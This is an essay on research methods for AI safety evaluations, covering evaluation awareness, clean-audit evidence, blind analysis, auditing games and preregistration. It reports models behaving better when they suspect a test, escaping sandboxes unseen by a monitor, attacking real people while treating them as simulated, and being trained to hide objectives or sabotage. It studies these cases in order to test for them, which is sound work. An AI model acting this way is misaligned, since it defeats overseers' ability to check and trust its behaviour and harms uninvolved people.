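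The choice between these measures makes a large difference. Suppose a model has a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% and behaves perfectly in the cases counted in *a*. If *a* is 43%, it misbehaves in about 1.8% of the other cases. If *a* is 96%, it misbehaves in 25% of them. The higher figure is a worst case, since a model can consider that something might be a test without acting differently because of it. cheema therefore asks Anthropic to report how common awareness is, how much it changes behaviour, and in which direction.

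Researchers often detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the AISI findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can reason that much without writing could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

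Monitoring models in use can partly replace testing them, but it has also become less reliable. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all runs. AISI tested it with its safeguards turned off.

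Researchers should still take bad behaviour seriously when a model thought the situation was a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

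XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict a better score, so the score alone cannot show which is correct.

### When finding nothing is evidence

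Developers also use audits to argue that a model has no serious hidden misalignment. The strength of a clean audit as evidence depends on how likely the audit was to find such a problem if it existed. If the audit would catch a dangerously misaligned model 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result favours safety by 1/0.2, or 5 to 1. If it would catch only 20% of such models, the ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25 to 1.

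Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on this kind of argument. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside summary, many of the report's claims depend on the assumption that models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without leaving evidence. Anthropic also argues that its alignment assessment is robust to evaluation awareness and that its training is unlikely to have overfitted to the assessment. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

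The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In terms of the likelihood ratio, METR thought the chance of a clean result from a more dangerous model might not be small.

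*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the related problem that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training just taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. A developer could help by training a model to misbehave covertly and measuring how often auditors who don't know about it find the problem. This would give an estimate of the detection rate, although a deliberately built fault may be easier to find than one that arises naturally.

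### How far apart training and testing should be

The blackmail team can separate its final test from its training in several ways, and they protect against different mistakes.

The test examples should stay out of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, and Chen and colleagues had the operating system block the agents' access to the hidden data. Keeping the examples out prevents memorisation, but a model trained on thousands of near copies of them would still pass the test.

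The test scenarios should also differ in kind from the training scenarios. After training a model on blackmail scenarios, the team could test whether it falsifies safety records or hides a costly mistake from a customer. Anthropic's honeypot-trained models improved on temptations like those in training but not on the wider audit. A team that tested only new examples of the same temptations would not have seen this difference.

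Evaluating a model in a format absent from its training tests whether it still behaves well in a different kind of work. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of chats and did not carry over well to agents that use tools. A team that trains a model on documents and conversations should test it while it edits files, sends messages and works through long tasks.

Separation by mechanism means choosing a test on which the team's explanation and its rivals predict different results. The invented trading world does this by making the charter and profit conflict. The blackmail team could test the rival explanation that its model has learned to recognise tests by running each scenario with and without a line announcing an evaluation, on both the old and new models. If the new model's blackmail rate depends much more on that line than the old model's does, better test recognition may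 account for part of the improvement. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, since a model might recognise the scenarios without the line.

A different team should write and run the last test. People who have read hundreds of failed transcripts know where the model tends to fail, and they can unintentionally build that knowledge into both the training data and the test. The testing team needs access to the model as well as to the developer's conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could examine its reasoning but could not run new tests for the review.

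After the blackmail team has finalized the model, it could ask another group to write scenarios, then run them once and report the result whatever it is. If the blackmail rate is too high and the team responds by training a model on another data mix, that model needs a new set of scenarios.

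## Blind analysis

Even when another group writes the final test, the blackmail team has to decide whether to believe the result. If the new model blackmails in 24% of the scenarios, the team will probably look for a mistake, and it may find that the grader counted emails in which the model only quoted somebody else's threat. If the rate is 6%, the team is less likely to look. Edge's *Blind Analysis*, a short essay on measurement in physics, describes the same habit among physicists. They tend to trust a value that matches the prediction and scrutinise one that doesn't, so they miss errors that produce the expected result.

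In a blind analysis, researchers hide or alter the result until they have settled on a method. They look for errors without knowing which corrections would move the result toward the one they want.

### How valid corrections bias a result

Suppose the honesty documents have no effect, so the true blackmail rate is 15%. A scoring mistake shifts the measured rate by 3 points and is equally likely to raise or lower it. If the mistake raises the rate to 18%, the disappointed team looks for the cause, finds it and corrects the rate to 15%. If the mistake lowers the rate to 12%, the team is pleased and reports 12%. On average, it reports

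$$\tfrac12\times 15\%+\tfrac12\times 12\%=13.5\%$$

Every correction was valid, yet the average is 1.5 points too low. A team that never looked for mistakes would report 18% half the time and 12% half the time, which averages to the correct 15%. Uneven checking makes the typical report more accurate, since half the reports are now exactly right. But the other half are all too low, so averaging the results of many hopeful teams would not remove the error. Using more scenarios would not help either, because the mistake affects every scenario.

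If the errors instead follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and researchers correct every unwelcome error and no welcome ones, the average result is off by *s*/√(2π), or about 0.4*s*.

### Physical constants

Physicists usually have an accepted value to compare their result with, so uneven checking pulls the result toward that value. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common kind of experimenter's bias in their field. Their classic example is four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s that were about 17 km/s too low. In a later review of the errors, the physicist Raymond Birge suggested that an investigator looks for errors until the result is close to the accepted value and then stops.

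Klein and Roodman also examined past measurements of four quantities in particle physics, including the lifetime of the neutron. They compared each measurement with the average accepted at the time and with the 2004 average. Chi-squared, which adds up the squared deviations in units of the stated uncertainty, should have been about 83 if the measurements scattered only by chance. It was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the 2004 averages, so the measurements were closer to the values accepted at the time than to the 2004 values.

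This is circumstantial evidence, as Klein and Roodman say. They chose the four quantities themselves, and experiments that share a technique can also share an undiscovered fault, which would produce the same pattern even if the checking were unbiased.

The best-known example is less well established. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge with falling oil drops and got a value about 0.6% too low, mainly because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In a 1974 graduation speech, Richard Feynman said that later results rose gradually to the modern value. According to Feynman, physicists looked for faults in numbers far above Millikan's and "didn't look so hard" at numbers closer to his. Klein and Roodman quote the speech as a warning but do not check whether its history is accurate.

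Feynman gave no figures, and the main correction to the electron's charge was not gradual. Around 1930, an X-ray method gave a clearly higher value, and physicists openly debated the discrepancy until new measurements of air's viscosity explained it. Some experimenters may still have checked high values harder, but the speech is more useful as a description of that habit than as evidence of how much it affected the measured charge.

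### Ways to hide the answer

In 1932, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in a way that kept him from working out the answer until the end. The calculation required the angle between the electron source and the detector, so he asked his machinist to make it close to 340 degrees but not exactly that. Dunnington then did all his checks and corrections without knowing the true angle.

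**Hiding the signal region.** Around 1990, the E791 experiment searched for a rare decay of a particle called the kaon. The physicists knew what mass and momentum the decay would produce, so they hid all events in and around that range. They used the other events to choose their selection rules and estimate the expected background before looking at the hidden region, which was empty. Klein and Roodman calculate how little bias could have produced a false discovery in such a search. Suppose a search starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of them. If each rule keeps just 1% more events than it should, the excess will look like a signal of about three standard deviations.

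The blackmail team could do the same by using transcripts from the old model and the three failed mixes to choose its grader, exclusions and threshold. It would open the honesty model's transcripts only after making these choices final.

**Adding a secret offset.** An experiment called KTeV measured a small difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter. Two earlier experiments had disagreed about its size. KTeV's software showed the physicists an altered result:

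$$\text{displayed result}=(\pm1)\times\text{true result}+C$$

The computer chose the sign and the constant *C* at random and kept both hidden. If the blackmail team's software chose a minus sign and *C* = 7, a 5-point fall in blackmail would appear as +12. If excluding garbled outputs then reduced the fall to 4 points, the display would change to +11. The team would know that the exclusion changed the result by one point, but not whether it made the honesty documents look more or less effective.

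The KTeV physicists had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating their errors, but they kept *C* hidden until a week before they announced the result.

An offset works less well when researchers can count the blackmail cases themselves. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada had a similar problem because its result depended on a count of neutrons. Its researchers added an unknown number of extra neutrons to the data and removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%, then reversed both changes shortly before publication. A colleague of the blackmail team could likewise add some blackmail transcripts from other models and hold back some of the real ones.

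**Scrambling labels.** The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in 2015 that other sciences should adopt blind analysis. Stanford News (2015) reports that their options included adding random noise to the data, shifting the results systematically, and scrambling the labels of the experimental conditions. For each of the blackmail team's scenarios, a program could toss a coin to decide whether to swap the names of the old and new models. If the two models behave differently in 20 scenarios, the scrambled scores will typically differ by about 2 points in either direction, whatever the true effect. Calling the models A and B throughout would hide less, because the team could see the size of the gap and guess its direction.

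Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends that blind analysis involve at least two people, a data manager who blinds the data and an analyst who designs the analysis. The analyst can still adapt to unforeseen oddities in the data, such as transcripts that break off mid-sentence.

### LIGO's planted signal

Researchers can also plant a false signal to test whether a whole organisation would find it and handle it properly. LIGO operates two detectors in the United States that measure gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space-time. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly. LIGO and its European partner Virgo had agreed that a few members could secretly add fake signals to the data, or add none, and record what they had done in a sealed envelope.

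On 16 September 2010, LIGO's detectors recorded what looked like two black holes or neutron stars merging. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists named it the Big Dog. As LIGO recounts, they knew it might be a fake but treated it as real. They alerted astronomers, who searched for an afterglow, and they spent months checking the instruments for faults. They estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They then wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked the work, and the scientists voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient.

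On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope in front of 300 people, with another 100 watching by video, and learned that the signal was fake.

The analysis had found the planted signal, but some details did not match. The fake signal represented a merger of a neutron star and a black hole, not two black holes, and its location was far from Canis Major. Within hours the scientists traced both discrepancies to bugs in the software that had created the fake. They were looking for errors after an unwelcome result, but they could check their explanation because the analysis recovered the correct values once they allowed for the bugs.

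Another search of the same data, for short bursts, did not result in a claimed detection. Hayama (2011) reports an estimate that noise would produce such an event once in 3.27 years, which was too often to meet the search's threshold of once in eight years. The two searches could therefore give different results for the same event, and neither group could adjust its threshold to fit the right answer.

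One planted signal shows that the scientists could detect a fairly strong event, but it gives little evidence of how often they would miss weaker ones or raise a false alarm. The possibility of a fake was also useful in itself, because it gave every scientist a reason to doubt the signal, whatever they had believed beforehand (slides from LIGO, 2017).

The blackmail team could create the same doubt with a dummy variant. A colleague would add a second copy of the old model to the new variants under a code name. If the team found an improvement in the dummy and started explaining it, they would learn how easily they explain noise. This takes only another 200 scenario runs. A model retrained on the old mix with a new seed would be a better dummy, because its score would also include the variation between training runs. The colleague could also add a model already known to blackmail less, to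 check that the eval can detect a real improvement.

### What gives the answer away

Hiding the final number is sometimes not enough. Physicists on the BABAR experiment studied a difference between two groups of particle decays and used a secret offset to conceal its size. But they had to check a plot of decay times in which the difference was visible, so they reversed the times for one group and shifted both by a hidden amount. They also left the fitted curve off the plot, because its smooth shape would have revealed the answer. In later rounds they found it simpler to plot the two groups together.

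In the blackmail team's case, the new model keeps mentioning honesty, so a grader might recognise it within a sentence and give it the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. File names, dates, and the order and length of the transcripts could also identify the model. The team could show graders only the model's emails, without its reasoning, or have another model paraphrase them. But a paraphrase might soften a threat, so people would need to compare some paraphrases with the originals.

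The team can test whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess which model wrote each transcript. Random guesses would be right about 50% of the time. Graders who couldn't recognise the models but expected the new one to be better might guess "new" whenever there was no blackmail and "old" otherwise, which would be right for 210 of the 400 transcripts, or 52.5%. To separate recognition from this expectation, the team should look at guesses among transcripts with the same outcome. If graders are right about 80% of the transcripts without blackmail, they can recognise the model.

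### When to reveal the answer

Before revealing the answer, the team should write down which checks it must finish, who decides whether to reveal it, and what it will do if something still looks wrong. Klein and Roodman recommend that a wider group than the analysts take part in the decision. For the blackmail team, a colleague outside the project could hold the key to the model names and release it only after approving the grader, exclusions and threshold.

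The team might still discover a mistake after unblinding, such as the grader's confusion about quoted threats. Klein and Roodman point out that a blind analysis does not oblige researchers to publish an answer they know is wrong, and they advise researchers to say which changes they made after unblinding. The team could report the rates before and after the correction, so that readers can see how much it changed the result.

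### Blinded scoring in a safety study

Gringras used blinding in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the study of models inside software scaffolds. Before scoring, a program gave the responses random identifiers and removed the model's written reasoning and anything that identified the model or the scaffold. This mattered for the 19.3% of answers that a language model graded. A fixed program extracted the other 80.7% from multiple-choice responses, and Gringras considers blinding unnecessary for those.

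Even when a program does the scoring, the person who writes its rules can be influenced by knowing the results. Gringras's program took the last valid answer in each response. Taking the last answer instead of the first made a material difference only for Llama 4, which often reasoned at length before answering. In one condition, it raised that model's score on the bias benchmark from 76.7% to 93.0%. Someone who knew the scores could have chosen between the two rules to favour or penalise Llama 4. Gringras guarded against this by preregistering the rule, not by blinding.

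Hiding a model's identity is harder when the grader may recognise its own writing. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models in the study, also served as a second grader for a sample of the responses. It agreed with the main grader on 95.4% of the labels for other models' responses and, calculated from the published counts, on 91.6% (598 of 653) of the labels for its own. Opus may have treated its own answers differently, or they may have been harder to classify. A third grader, preferably human and unaware of the source, could help decide between these explanations.

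### Auditing games

An auditing game applies blinding to the search for hidden misalignment. One group trains a model with a secret fault, and another investigates without knowing what the fault is. The first group can score the investigators because it knows the answer, as with LIGO's envelope.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They taught it 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained it to exploit them and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed.

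This suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to be sure. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, it had a one in four chance of being the team with limited access.

Success also depends on the model being audited. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. In the original game, two techniques that involved prompting the model to write as someone other than the assistant revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Both techniques almost always failed on the new model after it was trained to resist questioning.

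A later game also included models without a planted fault, so it could test for false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who usually works on Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the models and classified all five correctly. Someone who knew that there were three saboteurs would have a one in ten chance of guessing all five correctly, so the explicit examples of sabotage the researcher found are stronger evidence than the perfect score.

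Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts usually flagged the sabotage by the other two, but it lost those warnings when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and an overall report. Comparing the agent's report with a known answer produced this useful finding about the audit. However, none of the saboteurs had learned to hide from auditors, so the result is weak evidence about models that try to hide.

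### Costs and limits

Klein and Roodman answer the objection that researchers cannot debug data they cannot see. They say blinding should hide the result from the people who choose the analysis, but still let them look at data. Gringras found two scoring faults by reading raw prompts and answers, and both would have been visible with the model names removed. A blinded reader could still see that a prompt lacked its answer options.

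Some discoveries require seeing more of the data than a blind analysis allows. The physicist Burt Richter told Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare decay in which the team concentrated on reducing background, because an earlier experiment had set a very low upper limit on the signal. The signal was about 100 times larger than that limit, and the team could have seen it on the first day. One remedy for the blackmail team would be to study 40 of its 200 scenarios with the names showing and keep the rest blind. If it then left those 40 out of the final comparison, the standard error of each score would rise only from 2.5 to 2.8 points.

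Reading transcripts one by one is a more serious problem. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind method can work when people choose which events to keep by inspecting each one, because almost every event has something unusual about it. The blackmail team therefore needs written rules for exclusions, or readers who don't know which model produced a transcript or what the running total is.

Blinding also takes time. In the experiments Klein and Roodman describe, it slowed the work only because analysts checked more carefully before seeing the answer. In a tuning loop, though, the team needs each result to choose the next change. The team could blind every round with a script that scrambles the labels and reveals them after the checks, but picking the best of 20 mixes would still favor lucky scores. A reasonable compromise is to use quick, unblinded scores for routine tuning and save careful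 blinding for comparisons that will support a paper or a release decision.

Blinding also cannot fix a badly chosen measure. If the honesty documents have only taught the model to recognise tests, graders who don't know which model they are grading will still correctly report that blackmail fell from 15% to 10%.

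## Preregistration and recorded predictions

A preregistration is a dated public record of what researchers expect to find and how they will test it, made before they see the results. Even after a blind analysis, outsiders have only the blackmail team's word that it chose its grader before seeing the result, and a preregistration would give them a date to check.

Preregistration forms can be short. On AsPredicted, a widely used registry, researchers state whether any data exist yet and describe their hypothesis, outcome measure, conditions, analyses, exclusions and sample size. They can keep the form private until they are ready to publish.

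Anyone can compare a preregistration form with the finished paper. If the form names one grader and the paper uses another, the team changed graders. The comparison can also reveal a missing outcome, an extra hypothesis or a sample that grew after a disappointing result. Some of these changes are reasonable, but readers can judge them only if they know about them. The form does not reveal choices the team made before filing it, or show that the test measures what it is meant to measure. Gringras, for example, registered a test of sycophancy that turned out to consist of factual questions.

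### Heart trials and registered reports

Medicine adopted registration before psychology did. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

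Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If their researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate. This calculation doesn't show that the earlier researchers chose their main outcomes this way.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from other changes over time, because every registered trial is also a recent one. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one rival explanation, that later trials compared their treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos, because the share using placebos had hardly changed. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Also, according to the paper's list,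 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Those trials must have registered after they had started, so registration could limit what they reported but not their original design. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the link causal.

Psychology has a stricter format, the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

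Unlike ordinary papers, registered reports both fix the analysis in advance and guarantee publication of negative results. If the true success rate of all psychology studies were 44%, selective publication alone could raise the published rate to 96%, but only if every positive result appeared and about 97% of negative ones did not. Because that would be extreme, flexible analysis may well explain part of the gap, but the comparison cannot show how much. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, which would widen the gap.

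*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of preregistration. It excluded registered reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics from the same years. The share of positive results was almost identical in the two groups. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 people, against 116) and were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of the sample size needed. Larger samples should produce more positive results, which could hide a benefit of preregistration, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

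They also summarise two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, which mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistrations.

| Comparison | Positive results with registration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Irvin, heart trials | 8% | 57% |
| Scheel and colleagues, registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues, both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, both kinds | 64% | 79% |
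| Van den Akker and colleagues, ordinary preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

Some of the variation comes from how researchers counted. Scheel and colleagues coded one hypothesis per paper and accepted partial support, while van den Akker and colleagues tried to include every hypothesis. None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to preregister, and those who choose to may already be more careful. Still, the most closely matched comparison found no effect on positive results, which gives reason to doubt that filing a preregistration does much by itself.

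### How often researchers depart from their plans

One reason may be that researchers often don't follow their preregistered plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked how closely some of the first preregistered psychology studies kept to theirs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A solution to psychology's reproducibility problem just failed its first test*, an early version of the work covered 27 plans. The researchers had departed from every plan, and only one paper fully disclosed this.

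Larger studies found similar problems. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles. About 52% of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, which covered 300 studies, found that plans often lacked methodological detail and that researchers often departed from them without disclosing it. In another analysis, reported in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 of 92 published studies had fully followed their plans.

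A departure from the registered plan can be justified, since a researcher who discovers that a questionnaire is broken should stop using it. But if readers assume that a registered study followed its plan, an undisclosed change can mislead them more than the same change in an unregistered study. Somebody has to compare the registration with the paper, and the blackmail team could do most of that work by adding a table to its paper that lists each registered choice, what the team actually did, and the result under both.

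### The case against preregistration

Brian Nosek and colleagues made the best-known case for preregistration in *The preregistration revolution* (2018). They argue that people easily mistake an explanation formed after seeing data for a prediction, partly because results seem obvious in hindsight. Letting the data influence the choice of analysis, a problem known as forking paths, also makes *p*-values unreliable. Preregistration separates predictions from later explanations, and researchers can still explore as long as they label that work as exploratory.

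Aba Szollosi and colleagues replied in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that psychology's real weakness is its theories. A precise theory already determines what to measure and which results would count against it, but a prediction registered from a vague theory is little more than a guess, and a correct guess adds little understanding. If the blackmail team correctly predicts that honesty documents will reduce blackmail, it will still need the gardening documents to check whether calm prose caused the reduction. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* similarly calls preregistration and other reforms necessary but not sufficient, because even a literature full of replicable results might not produce cumulative knowledge.

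Berna Devezer and colleagues, in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021), argue that valid inference does not require preregistration, but that the analysis must account for how the researchers used the data. Suppose the blackmail team always looks at its data first, then tests whichever half of its scenarios, urgent or slow, shows the larger difference. If the halves are independent, the team can still keep its false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a *p*-value below about 2.5%.

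The statistics are right, but they depend on the rule. The 2.5% threshold is too lenient if the team would also have tested all 200 scenarios together or switched graders. Outsiders cannot know what the team would have done with other data, and the team may not know either. A registration gives outsiders evidence of the rule, but it does not itself make the inference valid.

A prominent paper meant to show that reforms of this kind work was later retracted. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues, including Nosek, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and then tried to replicate them. About 86% of the attempts succeeded, which they attributed to practices such as large samples and preregistration. Critics, including Devezer, pointed out that the project was originally designed to test whether effects shrink as people keep studying them.

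The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, the paper misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test and wrongly described the central analyses as preregistered. The notice also said that the researchers chose outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and reported data and analyses incompletely. The researchers agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but disputed the other concerns.

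The retraction does not show that preregistration fails. Dated records made it easier for critics to show that the paper's main question had changed. But even without flaws, the study would have been weak evidence for preregistration, because it had no comparison group of laboratories that did not use these practices.

### Preregistration in machine learning

The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. The first, described in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, aimed to weaken the incentive to beat the best existing score and leave out failures. Researchers submitted papers without results, and reviewers judged the argument and the proposed experiment. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, in *The pre-registration workshop*, repeated the exercise the next year. As Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) note in *Pre-registration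 for Predictive Modeling*, these were really registered reports, which are harder to organise than ordinary preregistrations because they need willing reviewers and not just someone to record the date.

Hofman and colleagues propose a two-part preregistration form. Before training, researchers record the question, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare with their own. They then develop the model freely. Before testing it, they record the final method, its settings and random seeds, any changes to the first part, and whether they have already used the test data.

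The way a problem is framed can decide the answer. In one example, a model predicts how often people will share a social media post. If the task is to predict whether a post will get at least ten shares, accuracy is close to 100%, because very few posts do. If the task is to predict the number of shares, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

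Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the preregistration form to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. They then asked what the students would do if the test score were disappointing. Three said they would keep to the plan, and the other three described going back to the test data, for example to change the settings and try again, even though they had just heard why this was a problem. Six answers to a hypothetical question are too little evidence to tell how common the habit is, but they show that people can fill in the form without understanding it. Jessica Hullman, a co-author, writes in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that "it's still an honor system".

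*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) extends preregistration to studies that treat AI agents as experimental subjects, as honeypot evals do. It lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust after seeing results. They include some that the blackmail team might not think of as choices, such as how many tokens the agent may use, whether it remembers earlier trials, which tools it has, and how often the software retries a failed response.

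To show how a researcher's choices can affect results, Vaccaro tested nine models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary first number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined the models with different prompts, questions and other choices to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and presented this as a robustness check.

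Researchers using Vaccaro's form list the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, and the grader's instructions. They also report how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Researchers who must adapt their methods during a study can register the rule for adapting in advance. For example, the blackmail team could write, "If the old model blackmails in fewer than 5% of the first 50 scenarios, we will switch to the harder set."

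The evidence Vaccaro cites for preregistration is weaker than the paper suggests. Vaccaro lists a study by van den Akker and colleagues among those showing that preregistered work reports smaller effects and more null results, but that study found no significant difference in either.

John Horton and colleagues object that registration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because they make it easier to keep searching for a result. Vaccaro is right to worry about searching, but a registration form cannot prevent it, because a researcher can run a thousand versions in secret, register the one that worked, and leave the form's pilot history blank.

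### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a list of eligible model families, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody outside the company that makes that model can have tried the analysis on it in advance. In their data, someone registering on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for an eligible model.

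Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or AI. Thomas and colleagues assumed that people wrote all the reviews, since they predate public chatbots. They counted a "hack" when a model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the second, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day should have fewer about half the time, and choosing it 53% of the time counted as a hack. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models.

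In the first task, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) in the second. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment before the last six models came out. Seven combinations had produced a hack on the latest model before registration, and six of these failed on the first eligible model released afterwards.

These figures need to be compared with chance. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) crossed the threshold. If each crossing were an independent accident, about three-quarters of the hacks would disappear on the next model through regression to the mean, and almost exactly that share did. In the peer review task, only 12% of results crossed the threshold but 26% of hacks carried over, so some prompts did seem to have a lasting effect.

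New data might therefore protect against hacking as well as a new model does. Someone could test this by trying the combinations that hacked the diary task on the same model with 100 new pairs of days. Thomas and colleagues reported a similar comparison for real effects, which the next model detected about as reliably as the old one, but they did not report a comparison for hacks.

The proposal still solves the problem of secret trials, and the blackmail team can use a version of it without waiting for anyone else's release. If the team registers its test before training the final models, nobody can have already tested them.

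### Predicting the results of safety evaluations

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a registry for the whole field but concluded that it probably wasn't a good idea. Researchers would submit plans in advance, and a linked journal would publish the results whatever they were. This would save others from repeating failures and give a truer picture of which methods work. But Scher objected that reviewing would take up experts' time, that a failed project is uninformative if its researchers were incompetent, and that some safety work is secret or dangerous to publish. Scher suggested small grants for writing up negative results instead.

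Private registration partly solves the secrecy problem, since a company can register a dated plan now and release it later. But a company could also file many plans and reveal only the successful one. Registries try to limit this: AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a set period.

A developer can also record predictions about its model without registering a whole study. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan proposes testing how well developers can predict eval results. A regulator would build a more varied set of evals from the developer's own and describe it to the developer. The developer would then predict the model's result on each new test without being able to run it. If the predictions were poor, the regulator could ask for more testing or delay the release.

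Chan notes that running more evals might be simpler than asking for predictions. Predictions instead test whether the developer understands its model well enough to say what it will do in situations nobody has tested. They also have to be more accurate than an easy guess. If the blackmail team's model blackmails in 10% of new scenarios, someone who always predicts "no blackmail" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of outsiders who know only basic facts about the model.

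Probabilities are more informative than yes-or-no answers, and the Brier score is a standard way to grade them. If *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score over *N* predictions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who gave every scenario a 10% chance of blackmail would score 0.09, so a developer that understands its model should score below that.

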